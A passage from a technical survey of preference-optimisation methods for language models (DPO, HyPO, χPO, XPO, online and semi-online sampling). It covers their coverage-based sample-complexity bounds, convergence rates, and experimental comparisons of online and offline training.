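Kim and colleagues prove that poor coverage slows learning for any method that relies on pairs from the starting policy. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a softmax policy whose logits are the reference's plus a linear function of known features. They also assume that the target π* belongs to this class. The proof constructs a hard case:

1. The starting policy gives one common response with probability 1 − ρ and shares the small remainder ρ equally among d rare responses.
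2. The target is nearly uniform over all d + 1 responses. It favours half of the rare ones slightly, by a factor of e^τ, and disfavours the other half by the same factor. There are exponentially many candidate targets of this kind, and any two of them disagree on a substantial share of the rare responses.
3. Labels can distinguish two candidates only when a pair contains a rare response. On average, one labelled pair provides at most ρτ² units of information about which candidate is correct.
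4. Picking out the correct candidate takes an amount of information proportional to d. If n pairs provide much less than this, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that any method picks the wrong one at least half the time.

Preferences of size τ ≈ √(d/(ρn)) are therefore too small to detect. For large enough n, some target in the class makes the expected errors at least a constant times

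d √(C/n) for the parameters, summed over responses, and C/n for KL(π* ‖ π̂),

where π̂ is the learned policy and C is of order d/ρ. This C is the worst feature coverage of any policy within a given distance of the target. The starting policy's own coverage constant is about 1/ρ, so the KL bound equals d/n, the usual error for estimating d unknown quantities, multiplied by 1/ρ.

With ten rare responses and ρ = 0.01, each rare response appears about twice in 1,000 pairs. Halving the parameter error takes four times as many pairs, and the factor C remains at every sample size. When fresh pairs are sampled from an improving policy instead, C matters mainly in the early rounds, as the next section shows.

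Earlier worst-case results showed that any learner, online or offline, may need about C samples to encounter a good response. Kim and colleagues add that offline learning remains slow after that point. The bound covers every method that uses only these labels, including fitting a reward model to them and then training the policy with PPO. Sampling fresh responses during training does not avoid the bound unless the oracle labels them.

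### Song and colleagues' case for online reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues instead compare DPO and IPO, which train directly on the fixed dataset, with an online method that fits a reward model to the same dataset. The online method then optimises reward minus a KL penalty on fresh responses scored by that model. Neither approach gets new labels from the oracle, so any advantage must come from how the methods use the existing ones.

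They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and pairs sampled from π_ref, and their argument has four steps.

1. **Fitting is accurate only on average.** A learned reward, or the reward implied by a DPO policy, has a small mean squared error on responses from π_ref. It may be far off on responses that π_ref rarely or never produces.
2. **For DPO, this is not enough.** Suppose π_ref produces only y₁ and y₂, and the implied rewards of both are too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, each response then has about 10% less probability than it should, and the missing probability can go to a third response, y₃. Because π_ref never produces y₃, the KL divergence is infinite and J = −∞. For IPO, even an exact minimiser of the loss can have this problem.
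3. **A bounded reward limits the online policy.** If the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the policy that is optimal for it has KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. It cannot give y₃ any probability.
4. **Local coverage then suffices.** The online policy's shortfall in J is at most a constant times C_local √e, where e is the mean squared error of the reward and the local constant uses κ = 2R/β. The corresponding bound for DPO contains the global constant.

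The argument depends most on the third step. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also make the online method fail if the learned reward for y₃ could grow without limit. They consider a bound reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, has no such bound.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because the local constant can also be very large. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, some response has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹ under π_ref, so the global constant is about 10⁴⁷⁰ or more if any policy is allowed. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the local constant covers only policies with a KL divergence of at most 20. If the rarest response under π_ref has probability 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, a policy that gives it 1.8% of the time and otherwise follows π_ref is within that limit, and the local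 constant is still about 10⁴⁶⁸.

The argument can be repaired because the exact online optimum satisfies more than a KL limit. It is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), so no response can be more than e^(2R/β) times as likely as under π_ref. With the same values, this bound is about 5 × 10⁸, which is very large but far below 10⁴⁶⁸. The bound can replace the local constant in the proof if the true rewards lie within the same limits.

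The result for DPO also concerns only what a good fit to the data guarantees. A disastrous policy can fit the data well, but gradient descent from π_ref may never reach it. Song and colleagues note that their analysis is statistical and leaves out optimisation.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises the result differently. It defines partial coverage as coverage of the optimal policy alone, and attributes the online advantage to exploring regions that the data missed. But Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal policy is not enough for online methods with a KL penalty. Their proof also does not rely on exploration, because the reward model stays fixed during training and the penalty discourages responses outside the data.

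### HyPO: fresh samples without labels

If DPO's weakness is an uncontrolled KL divergence, fresh samples can help without any new labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) minimises

L_DPO + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the weight of the added penalty. Each step computes the DPO loss on a batch from the fixed dataset. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate the gradient of the KL term. HyPO needs no reward model or value network.

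In the three-response example, a very small λ selects (0.47, 0.17, 0.36), the minimiser of the DPO loss closest to the reference. This rules out the policy that gives C 99% of the time, but C still has four times its ideal probability, and J is only 1.04. The penalty limits the damage from missing comparisons but provides no information about C's quality.

Song and colleagues prove the same local-coverage bound for a version of HyPO with a strict KL limit. The fix for online reinforcement learning does not work for this version, because individual responses can still become far more likely than under π_ref when the KL limit is the only constraint.

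They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

DPO and HyPO both used β = 0.05, so the comparison does not show whether a larger β would have helped DPO as much. HyPO's win rate was still below those published for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

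On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09, close to the 8.10 before training, while DPO fell to 7.75. HyPO also used a length penalty here, which may account for some of the difference. HyPO's training took 18 hours instead of three because of the extra sampling.

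### A stronger penalty for rare responses

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask whether poor results with incomplete data are unavoidable or caused by the algorithm. They conclude that the KL penalty is partly responsible, because it grows only with the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), while the uncertainty about a response grows with the ratio itself.

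The χPO method changes DPO mainly by replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). This corresponds to adding a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the average of (z − 1)² under π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. With the χ² penalty added, the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

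With a suitable β, the shortfall in expected reward relative to any chosen policy is at most of order √(C/n), where C is that policy's single-policy constant. The bound also has a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It requires Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum and a limit on the implied rewards. The best β depends on C, which a developer does not know. For DPO, the corresponding constant is the largest single-policy constant in the policy class.

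The result compares χPO with policies that the data cover well, so it does not guarantee that χPO will find the best response if the data omit it. χPO therefore does not solve the identification problem. Huang and colleagues also show that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, which may be cyclic. Showing that no other policy beats a given one also requires data on its possible opponents.

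*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL regularisation is strictly worse than the stronger χ² regularisation in the worst case, but that the gap stays limited if the allowed policies remain near π_ref.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on the objective. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, given adequate coverage, optimising the fitted model under a KL penalty can reach an error of ε with about 1/ε comparisons. Huang and colleagues' bound requires about 1/ε², partly because they measure error in reward without the penalty. The 2025 result instead measures the shortfall in J, which under Bradley–Terry is β KL(π ‖ π*) and is proportional to the square of a small parameter error.

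### When fixed data are enough

All these limits depend on which pairs the dataset contains and on how the policy generalises. Song and colleagues illustrate the role of generalisation with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Here the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (In the paper the two weights are reversed, which would make the third response the worst.) The data contain only the first two responses.

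If the policy's logits are linear in these features, the margin between the third and second responses must equal the margin between the second and first. The data determine the margin between the first two, so they also show that the third response is best. π(y)/μ(y) is infinite for the third response because it is missing from the data, but the feature constant for a uniform policy is only 2.7 if the data contain the other two equally often. With a uniform reference and β = 1, DPO would correctly give the third response 99% of the probability and make both responses in the data less likely.

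Song and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, where the data covered 50 responses but not the best one. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely. Developers often see preferred training examples become less likely with DPO. This is not always a sign of failure, because whether it is harmful depends on which responses become more likely instead.

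A developer can also choose the pairs deliberately. Kim and colleagues adapt G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses experimental observations to minimise the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Their design selects prompts and responses so that the feature constant for any policy is at most d², where d is the number of features, or at most d if there is only one prompt. In the lower-bound example, the design samples all the responses equally often, including those the starting policy rarely produces. The slow rate in that example comes from sampling from the starting policy, so it does not apply to every fixed dataset.

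Their full algorithm takes half of its data from this design and half from the current policy. After two rounds, its error no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. The developer can work out the design before training begins, but the method requires known features and a separate optimisation over the possible responses to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a version that needs less computation could avoid going through all the prompts.

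## How fast training converges with online sampling

Training can be slow because it needs many gradient steps, even when every gradient is exact, or because it needs many labels, even when the optimiser fits them perfectly. Two analyses of online DPO each examine one of these requirements. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) counts gradient steps and mostly assumes exact gradients, which excludes label noise. Kim and colleagues count labels and do not account for the number of gradient steps, because they assume that the optimiser minimises the loss on each batch exactly.

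### Convergence in gradient steps

Shi and colleagues study a finite set of N responses, each with its own logit. Preferences follow Bradley–Terry with rewards between 0 and 1, and training starts at π_ref. The error for a pair is

δ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') − βh(y, y'),

which is zero on every pair exactly when π = π*. The DPO gradient instead contains the weight derived earlier, the oracle's probability minus the policy's:

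w(y, y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) − σ(βh(y, y')).

If the sampler chooses both responses uniformly, then with a suitable learning rate one gradient step changes the error to

δ_new(y, y') = δ(y, y') − (4/N) Σ_u [ w(y, u) − w(y', u) ],

where u runs over all N responses. If σ were a straight line with slope ¼, w would equal δ/4, the sum would equal Nδ(y, y')/4, and a single step would remove the whole error. In fact σ flattens away from zero, so the step falls short on pairs with a large reward gap. Shi and colleagues show that the slope stays above about 0.177 during training and that each step therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 2 − 8 × 0.177, or about 0.588. After T steps, every error is at most 0.588^T.

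This exponential decrease in error is called linear convergence. A better learning rate cannot speed it up much. For three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, Shi and colleagues prove that uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly near the optimum, for any learning rate up to twice the one above. The slope of σ differs from pair to pair, so no single learning rate can correct for all the slopes.

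A sampler can correct for them by choosing pairs more often where σ is flatter. Shi and colleagues propose two, each of which sometimes chooses both responses uniformly and otherwise chooses them from two opposed distributions:

- The reward-guided sampler chooses one response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r(y)).
- The policy-guided sampler replaces r(y) with the policy's implied reward, so the probabilities are proportional to (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β and its inverse.

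With the right mixing proportions, the weight on each pair becomes w divided by the slope of σ. PILAF uses the same cancellation, but with the current policy instead of the uniform distribution. The error after each step is proportional to the square of the previous error, so convergence is quadratic.

| Sampler | Bound after T steps | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.20 | 0.07 |
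| Reward-guided | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 0.008 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Policy-guided | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 0.03 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The reward-guided sampler needs the true rewards, so only the policy-guided one is practical. With two responses, it reduces to Newton's method for solving σ(βh) = p. If the reward gap is 1, its errors after one, two and three steps are 0.076, 0.0013 and 0.0000004. With uniform sampling, the errors are 0.076, 0.015 and 0.0032.

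### Noisy gradients and language models

With noisy gradients, the error cannot shrink indefinitely. Let ν be the noise in each component of the gradient, divided by βN. Shi and colleagues prove that if ν is below 1/576, either mixed sampler brings the root-mean-square error below 14ν in about log₂(1/ν) steps. With ν = 0.001, the error is below 0.014 after nine steps. For this result, the policy-guided sampler must also randomly reject some of the pairs whose implied reward gap exceeds 1. Uniform sampling has no matching guarantee, and Shi and colleagues leave its behaviour under noise as an open problem.

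The condition on ν is very hard to meet when the noise comes from 0/1 labels. At the first step with two responses, the variance of the scaled gradient is about 2/m for a batch of m pairs, so ν < 1/576 requires more than half a million labels per step. The final error is proportional to ν, and so to 1/√m, which means that halving the error takes four times as many labels. Quadratic convergence reduces the number of steps but doesn't change this relation.

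In simulations with 20 responses, both mixed samplers beat uniform sampling, whether the gradients were exact or noisy. Most of the benefit came from the pairs with opposed distributions, but those pairs alone did not give a stable advantage.

For language models, uniform sampling over all texts would produce gibberish. Shi and colleagues therefore replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. Some pairs then contain two ordinary samples from π. In the others, one response comes from a distribution proportional to π^(3/2) π_ref^(−1/2) and the other from one proportional to π^(1/2) π_ref^(1/2), both approximated by mixing logits. They trained Alpaca-7B on safety prompts and OpenLLaMA-3B on general instructions for three rounds. A fixed reward model supplied preference probabilities, and the same model then computed win rates against the starting policy on test prompts:

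| Source of the pairs | Safety prompts | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both from π_ref | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from π | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from π, one from π_ref | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain over sampling from π_ref comes from simply using the current policy. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 points on safety prompts and 0.9 on general instructions, where its standard deviation over three seeds was 1.7. The mixing proportions also differed from the theory. The paper's formula gives a 96% share of opposed pairs on safety prompts and 61% on general instructions, but the runs used 70% and 100%, so there was no mixing on general instructions.

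### Coverage improvement

Many labels, however, can be useless. In the earlier example with two responses, a policy that gives the better one 1% of the time produces about 20 informative pairs per 1,000. If training raises that probability to 0.3, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 420. Each batch moves the policy to a region where its own samples provide more information about the target, an effect Kim and colleagues call coverage improvement.

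The estimate from the first batch does not have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose the oracle prefers the better response with probability 0.8 and β = 0.37, so that the best policy gives that response 30% of the time. An estimate of the oracle's log-odds from twenty informative labels has a standard error of 0.56. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the new policy gives the better response 9% of the time, and 16% of the next batch is informative. If it is one standard error too high, those figures are 66% and 45%. Only 2% of the first batch was informative.

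The learner needs 2,500 informative labels to reduce the standard error to 0.05. A fixed sampler would need about 126,000 pairs to supply them. A learner that uses 1,000 pairs for a first batch and then samples near the best policy needs about 7,000 pairs in total.

Kim and colleagues prove a general version for a simple form of on-policy DPO. In each of K rounds, the current policy generates n pairs, the oracle labels them, and the optimiser minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. They make these assumptions:

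- Preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and the labels come from those preferences.
- The policy has the form π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) is a vector of d known features of length at most 1. The target π* has this form too, with parameters θ* at distance at most R from the starting point θ = 0.
- Under π*, the features have a variance of at least λ > 0 in every direction.
- C(r) is the worst feature coverage of π* by any policy whose parameters lie within distance r of θ*. Its square root, or that of a suitable upper bound, is a convex function of r. The crude bound e^(2r) always qualifies.
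- β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded, and d grows at most polynomially with R.

C is short for C(R), the worst coverage the learner might face at the start. If the parameters are within distance r of the target before a round, their squared distance after the round is, with high probability, at most of order R²C(r)/n, leaving out factors of d, 1/λ and logarithms. A batch somewhat larger than C therefore brings the policy closer to the target. C(r) is smaller closer to the target, so the next batch of the same size brings the policy closer still. Once r is about 1, coverage is no longer a problem, and the error is of the usual order 1/√n.

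### The number of labels

Let ε be the distance from θ* that the learner wants to reach. Leaving out the same factors, the comparison is:

- An offline learner whose pairs all come from the starting policy needs at least order C/ε² labels. This is the lower bound from the discussion of fixed datasets.
- On-policy DPO needs order R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε) labels in total, whichever is larger, spread over about ln(R/ε) rounds.

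For R = 5 and C = 10,000, ignoring constants, this gives:

| ε | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

Kim and colleagues describe the gap as exponential, which is true of the factor that multiplies C. That factor is 1/ε² offline and ln(R/ε) on-policy. Once ε is small, the total number of on-policy labels still grows as 1/ε², so the advantage is a constant factor of C/R², or 400 in this example. For a rough answer (ε = 1), on-policy sampling has no advantage, because both learners have to collect the first informative labels.

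The constants are too large for the theorem to predict real label counts. With ten features, λ = 0.1 and βR = 1, the guarantee requires batches of more than 280,000 × C pairs. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of about d for the usual Euclidean distance. The theorem does support conclusions about how label counts scale when the features are known and the policy can represent the target.

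It also suggests how to divide a budget. If C(r) grows somewhat faster than r², a learner can start with a large batch, shrink the batches as coverage improves, and finish with one large batch for precision. The total is then on the order of the first and last batches combined. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels may be most useful early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end.

When a reward model returns scores, training has no label noise to average out. Kim and colleagues prove that for methods that regress on reward differences, such as the corrected versions of REBEL, the error then falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. This result uses a different measure of coverage, based on average absolute deviations instead of variances.

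### Two rounds with a designed sampler

On-policy DPO still needs a first batch of order C, which can be enormous. Kim and colleagues avoid this by mixing in pairs from the G-optimal design mentioned earlier. They construct it in four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response, relative to the average response.
2. Subtract that average from the features of every response to the prompt.
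3. Solve a second design problem over prompts and responses together, using the centred features, and keep only its distribution over prompts.
4. Sample prompts from step 3 and responses from step 1. This is the preferential optimal design.

Training then takes two rounds of DPO, each with half its pairs from the design and half from the current policy.

In the first round, the designed pairs limit the error on every response, including those that π_ref almost never produces. The resulting policy may not be very accurate, but it covers π* well. The second round samples from this policy, so it collects preferences on responses that are likely under π*, and the policy fitted to them is accurate on those responses.

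Each round needs order dR²/ε² labels, where ε now measures the error over responses from π* and must be below order 1/d. Neither C nor λ appears in this expression. An earlier exploration method, GSHF, uses batches of similar size, but it needs a number of rounds proportional to d and must recompute its exploration policy after each round. The search over responses in step 1 makes the design impractical for free text.

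### Why on-policy sampling can be both slow and fast

The two analyses seem to disagree about ordinary on-policy DPO, largely because they use different baselines and vocabulary. Shi and colleagues classify it as a version of their slower, uniform sampler and compare its rate with that of a better sampler. Kim and colleagues credit it with a large gain over training on a fixed dataset. Shi's "slow" rate of 0.588^T and Kim's "fast" rate are both geometric, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor, per step in Shi's analysis and per round in Kim's.

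They also measure different things. With exact gradients, even a pair that occurs once in a million samples contributes its exact share to every step, so an offline sampler never lacks information. When the optimiser fits each batch exactly, the curvature of σ no longer slows training, so Shi's correction cannot speed it up. On-policy DPO can therefore take more steps than a mixed sampler and still need far fewer labels than an offline learner.

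Shi's classification is also loose. It treats on-policy DPO as uniform sampling over responses weighted by π^(2β), and offline DPO as the same with weights π_ref^(2β). This puts both in the same class even though their weights differ. The bound of 0.588^T applies to unweighted sampling. If the policy gives one of two responses 1% of the time, pairs containing both responses make up 2% of its samples, against 50% under uniform sampling, and the exact gradient is 25 times smaller. When the probability reaches 0.3, the share is 42%, close to that of uniform sampling. Coverage improvement therefore speeds up on-policy DPO even when gradients are exact.

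### When good responses are too rare to sample

On-policy sampling improves coverage only after the first informative labels arrive. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can take a very long time in online DPO that adds one pair per round and refits the policy to all pairs so far. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with two responses in which, with at least a constant probability, every policy from the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best J by at least 1/8. The reference policy in this problem rarely gives the better response, so the learner may never see it.

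Xie and colleagues call ordinary on-policy sampling passive exploration because nothing in it encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. Kim and colleagues accept this lower bound because their result is about how quickly the error falls after the first success.

XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, shortens the wait by changing online DPO in two ways. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, y'_i in round i, comes from π_ref. The new policy then minimises

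(sum of DPO losses on all pairs so far) + ω Σ_i log π(y'_i),

where ω > 0 sets the strength of exploration. The added term lowers the probability of responses that π_ref typically produces, which leaves more probability for the others.

Suppose π_ref gives the better of two responses 1% of the time, and the learner has so far seen only pairs in which both responses are the common one. The DPO loss on these pairs does not depend on the policy, so online DPO does not update it. XPO makes the common response as unlikely as the policy class allows, so the next sample is probably the rare one. If the rare response wins, the policy has found a good response, and if it loses, training on the labels shifts the policy back toward the common one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty.

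This simple term works because the formula for the best policy implies that β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) minus the best achievable J for that prompt. A policy that gives typical reference responses a low probability therefore implies a high achievable J. The DPO losses keep the policy's implied rewards consistent with the comparisons already made, and the added term selects the policy with the highest implied J among those that fit.

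The guarantee for XPO depends on coverability, which is the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y) over all responses y and all policies π in the class, when the sampling distribution μ is chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. With two responses, coverability is at most 2 even if π_ref produces one of them only once in a million samples, because μ can be uniform. To reduce the shortfall in J to ε, XPO needs a number of labels proportional to coverability divided by ε², with no factor exponential in 1/β. The bound does grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and Xie and colleagues consider this growth unavoidable under Bradley–Terry.

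This guarantee assumes the optimiser finds the exact minimum in every round. The added term makes the problem non-convex even for policies that are linear in known features, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder to solve as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. Coverability can also be as large as the number of possible responses if the policy class is very flexible.

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive a similar method, VPO, starting from the reward model. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and add a term for the value that the best policy would achieve under it. Online, this term favours rewards with a high achievable value, which encourages exploration, while offline its sign is reversed to favour cautious estimates. Like DPO, VPO expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Xie and colleagues point out that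 VPO's online guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL weight, which XPO's guarantee avoids.

Choosing pairs more carefully can also save labels. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, criticize both exploration and the usual active selection for relying on the model's uncertainty. The model may be uncertain about a pair even when the user's past choices already determine the answer, for instance because they show how much clarity the user will give up for accuracy. Their method uses lightweight automatic checkers to score candidates on such attributes and discards those that earlier choices rule out. It then asks the user about the pair with the strongest unresolved trade-off. Under certain conditions, including that every inferior candidate trails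 a better one by a fixed margin, the number of wasted questions over T rounds grows only as (log T)².

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to show that optimism is unnecessary. Its algorithm fits a preference or reward model to all the labels so far and uses the best KL-regularised policy for that model, with no bonus for uncertainty. One response in each pair comes from this policy and the other from π_ref. Regret, the total shortfall over T rounds, grows only as log T. This holds for Bradley–Terry rewards and for general preferences, where the target is the Nash equilibrium.

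The KL penalty keeps regret to about log T for two reasons. First, with rewards between 0 and 1, any optimal policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under π_ref, so the learner never completely stops sampling any response. Second, as in the offline case, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the estimation error. The squared error is of order 1/t after t labels, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. Without the penalty, the standard worst-case regret is of order √T.

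However, the bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β). The next table sets it beside the lower bound of Xie and colleagues.

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Factor in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lower bound does not apply | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | lower bound does not apply | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

The two results are compatible because greedy sampling is efficient as the number of rounds grows with β held fixed, but the initial delay can grow exponentially as β shrinks. Kim and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The lower bound is irrelevant at the top of that range and severe at the bottom, and the upper bound is too loose to show how long the delay is. The simulations in *Greedy Sampling* used β = 1 and six responses, a setting that hardly requires exploration. Greedy and optimistic sampling performed similarly,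 though greedy sampling had slightly higher regret.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives another reason why greedy methods succeed. Regret in J measures how well the learner recovers every probability in π*, but a developer may only need the reward model to rank the right response first. The paper measures the reward lost by always choosing the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Under this measure, the total loss of greedy online training stays bounded however long training runs. Even offline learning from π_ref needs only order log(1/ε) comparisons to reach an expected loss of ε.

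The argument relies on the assumption that, under every reward function in the class, the best response has a higher reward than every other response by at least a fixed margin. Once the estimation error is small compared with that margin, the top-ranked response is correct despite the remaining error. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of labels.

Coverage still determines how fast the probability of error falls. If the oracle prefers the better of two responses with probability 0.8, the chance that n pairs fail to identify it is at most (1 − 0.2q)^n, where q is the share of pairs that contain both responses. This bound is about 0.996^n for a sampler that gives the better response 1% of the time and 0.9^n for a balanced one, so the skewed sampler needs about 27 times as many labels for the same confidence. The fixed margin is also a strong assumption for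 text, where a good answer usually has many paraphrases of almost equal quality. Confusing two of them reduces reward only slightly, but the proof of bounded loss no longer applies.

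## Experiments comparing online and offline sampling

In theory, online sampling helps because the pairs consist of responses the current policy produces. Comparing an online method with an offline one does not test this directly, because online runs usually differ in other ways too. They often train on more labelled pairs, a learned model usually supplies the labels, and the losing responses are the policy's own mistakes. Any of these could account for a gain, so how to interpret the gain depends on which of them the experiment controlled for.

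### The first comparisons

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues trained models on newly sampled pairs, using a second language model to judge them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the method works with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. Guo and colleagues found that offline DPO soon stops improving, and Kim and colleagues later confirmed this in a more controlled setting.

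In the summarisation experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, online IPO beat online DPO by 0.608 to 0.392, with a standard deviation of 0.038 across pairings of three seeds. Both methods used online sampling, and the same 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs for each, so the result concerns the choice of loss and is not evidence for or against online sampling.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training directly. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model relabelled four datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels with the IPO loss. The online arm used only the same gold labels to fit a 770-million-parameter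 preference model, which then labelled pairs sampled during training. The gold model scored both arms by their win rate against a fixed opponent.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not at equal compute. They tuned the offline arm more, trying three learning rates, three penalty weights and runs up to five times as long, while the online arm used a single setting. Online training still generally performed better at a given KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. In both arms, the win rate eventually fell as the policy moved further from the starting model.

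### Testing the explanations

One possible explanation is coverage, since an online run includes responses from a series of policies. Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training in the original order reproduces the online run because every update is the same. Training in random order was hardly better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Because the shuffled data contained the same pairs and labels, neither the number of labels nor their source can explain the remaining gap.

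Poor responses in the original dataset might also have held the offline arm back. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly and left it far worse than the policy that wrote them. In theory, IPO finds the policy that does best, after the penalty, against the policy that supplies the pairs, so the result should have been strong. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every response. One plausible mechanism is that the starting model rarely writes either response in such a pair, so training can change their relative probability while barely affecting what the model usually writes.

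The results give little support to a further explanation, that online sampling does better because its preference model is a more accurate classifier. The preference models predicted the gold labels more accurately than the policies did, with training accuracies of about 70–90% against a peak of about 70% for offline policies. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately did not produce noticeably better responses. Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies even though they classified the original dataset no better than chance.

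Larger policies slowly narrowed the gap between offline and online training. Tang and colleagues trained policies of up to 11 billion parameters with the same preference model as before. On two of the three tasks they tested, policies trained on shuffled online data came much closer to the online result as their size increased, while those trained on ordinary offline data improved more slowly relative to it. These models are small and old by current standards, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer ones.

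Tang and colleagues also tested a loss that ignores the losing response. That result is more useful for judging the role of negative examples, discussed below.

### How often to refresh the sampler

In semi-online training, the model that generates the responses receives new weights only every s updates. Setting s = 1 gives online training, and never refreshing the weights gives offline training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* varies s for DPO, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

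The paper covers two kinds of task. For mathematics, an automatic checker marked answers to problems from the NuminaMath dataset, and each pair combined a correct answer with an incorrect one. For general instructions, training used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for response length.

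| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
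| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The online and semi-online scores differ by about the standard error, which is 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the online gain on that test.

On general instructions, offline DPO achieved only about a quarter of the online gain on AlpacaEval. It achieved nearly half with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, so the size of the gap depends on the judge. Semi-online training again came close to online training, except that with a refresh every ten updates it scored 43.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for online DPO. With the older judge, the scores were 59.4 and 60.1.

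The tolerable delay also depended on the task. On general instructions, training with a refresh every 100 updates was too unstable to use with the chosen settings. One pass through the 1,000 prompts took 32 updates, so the policy would have trained on about three passes of responses from the same old model.

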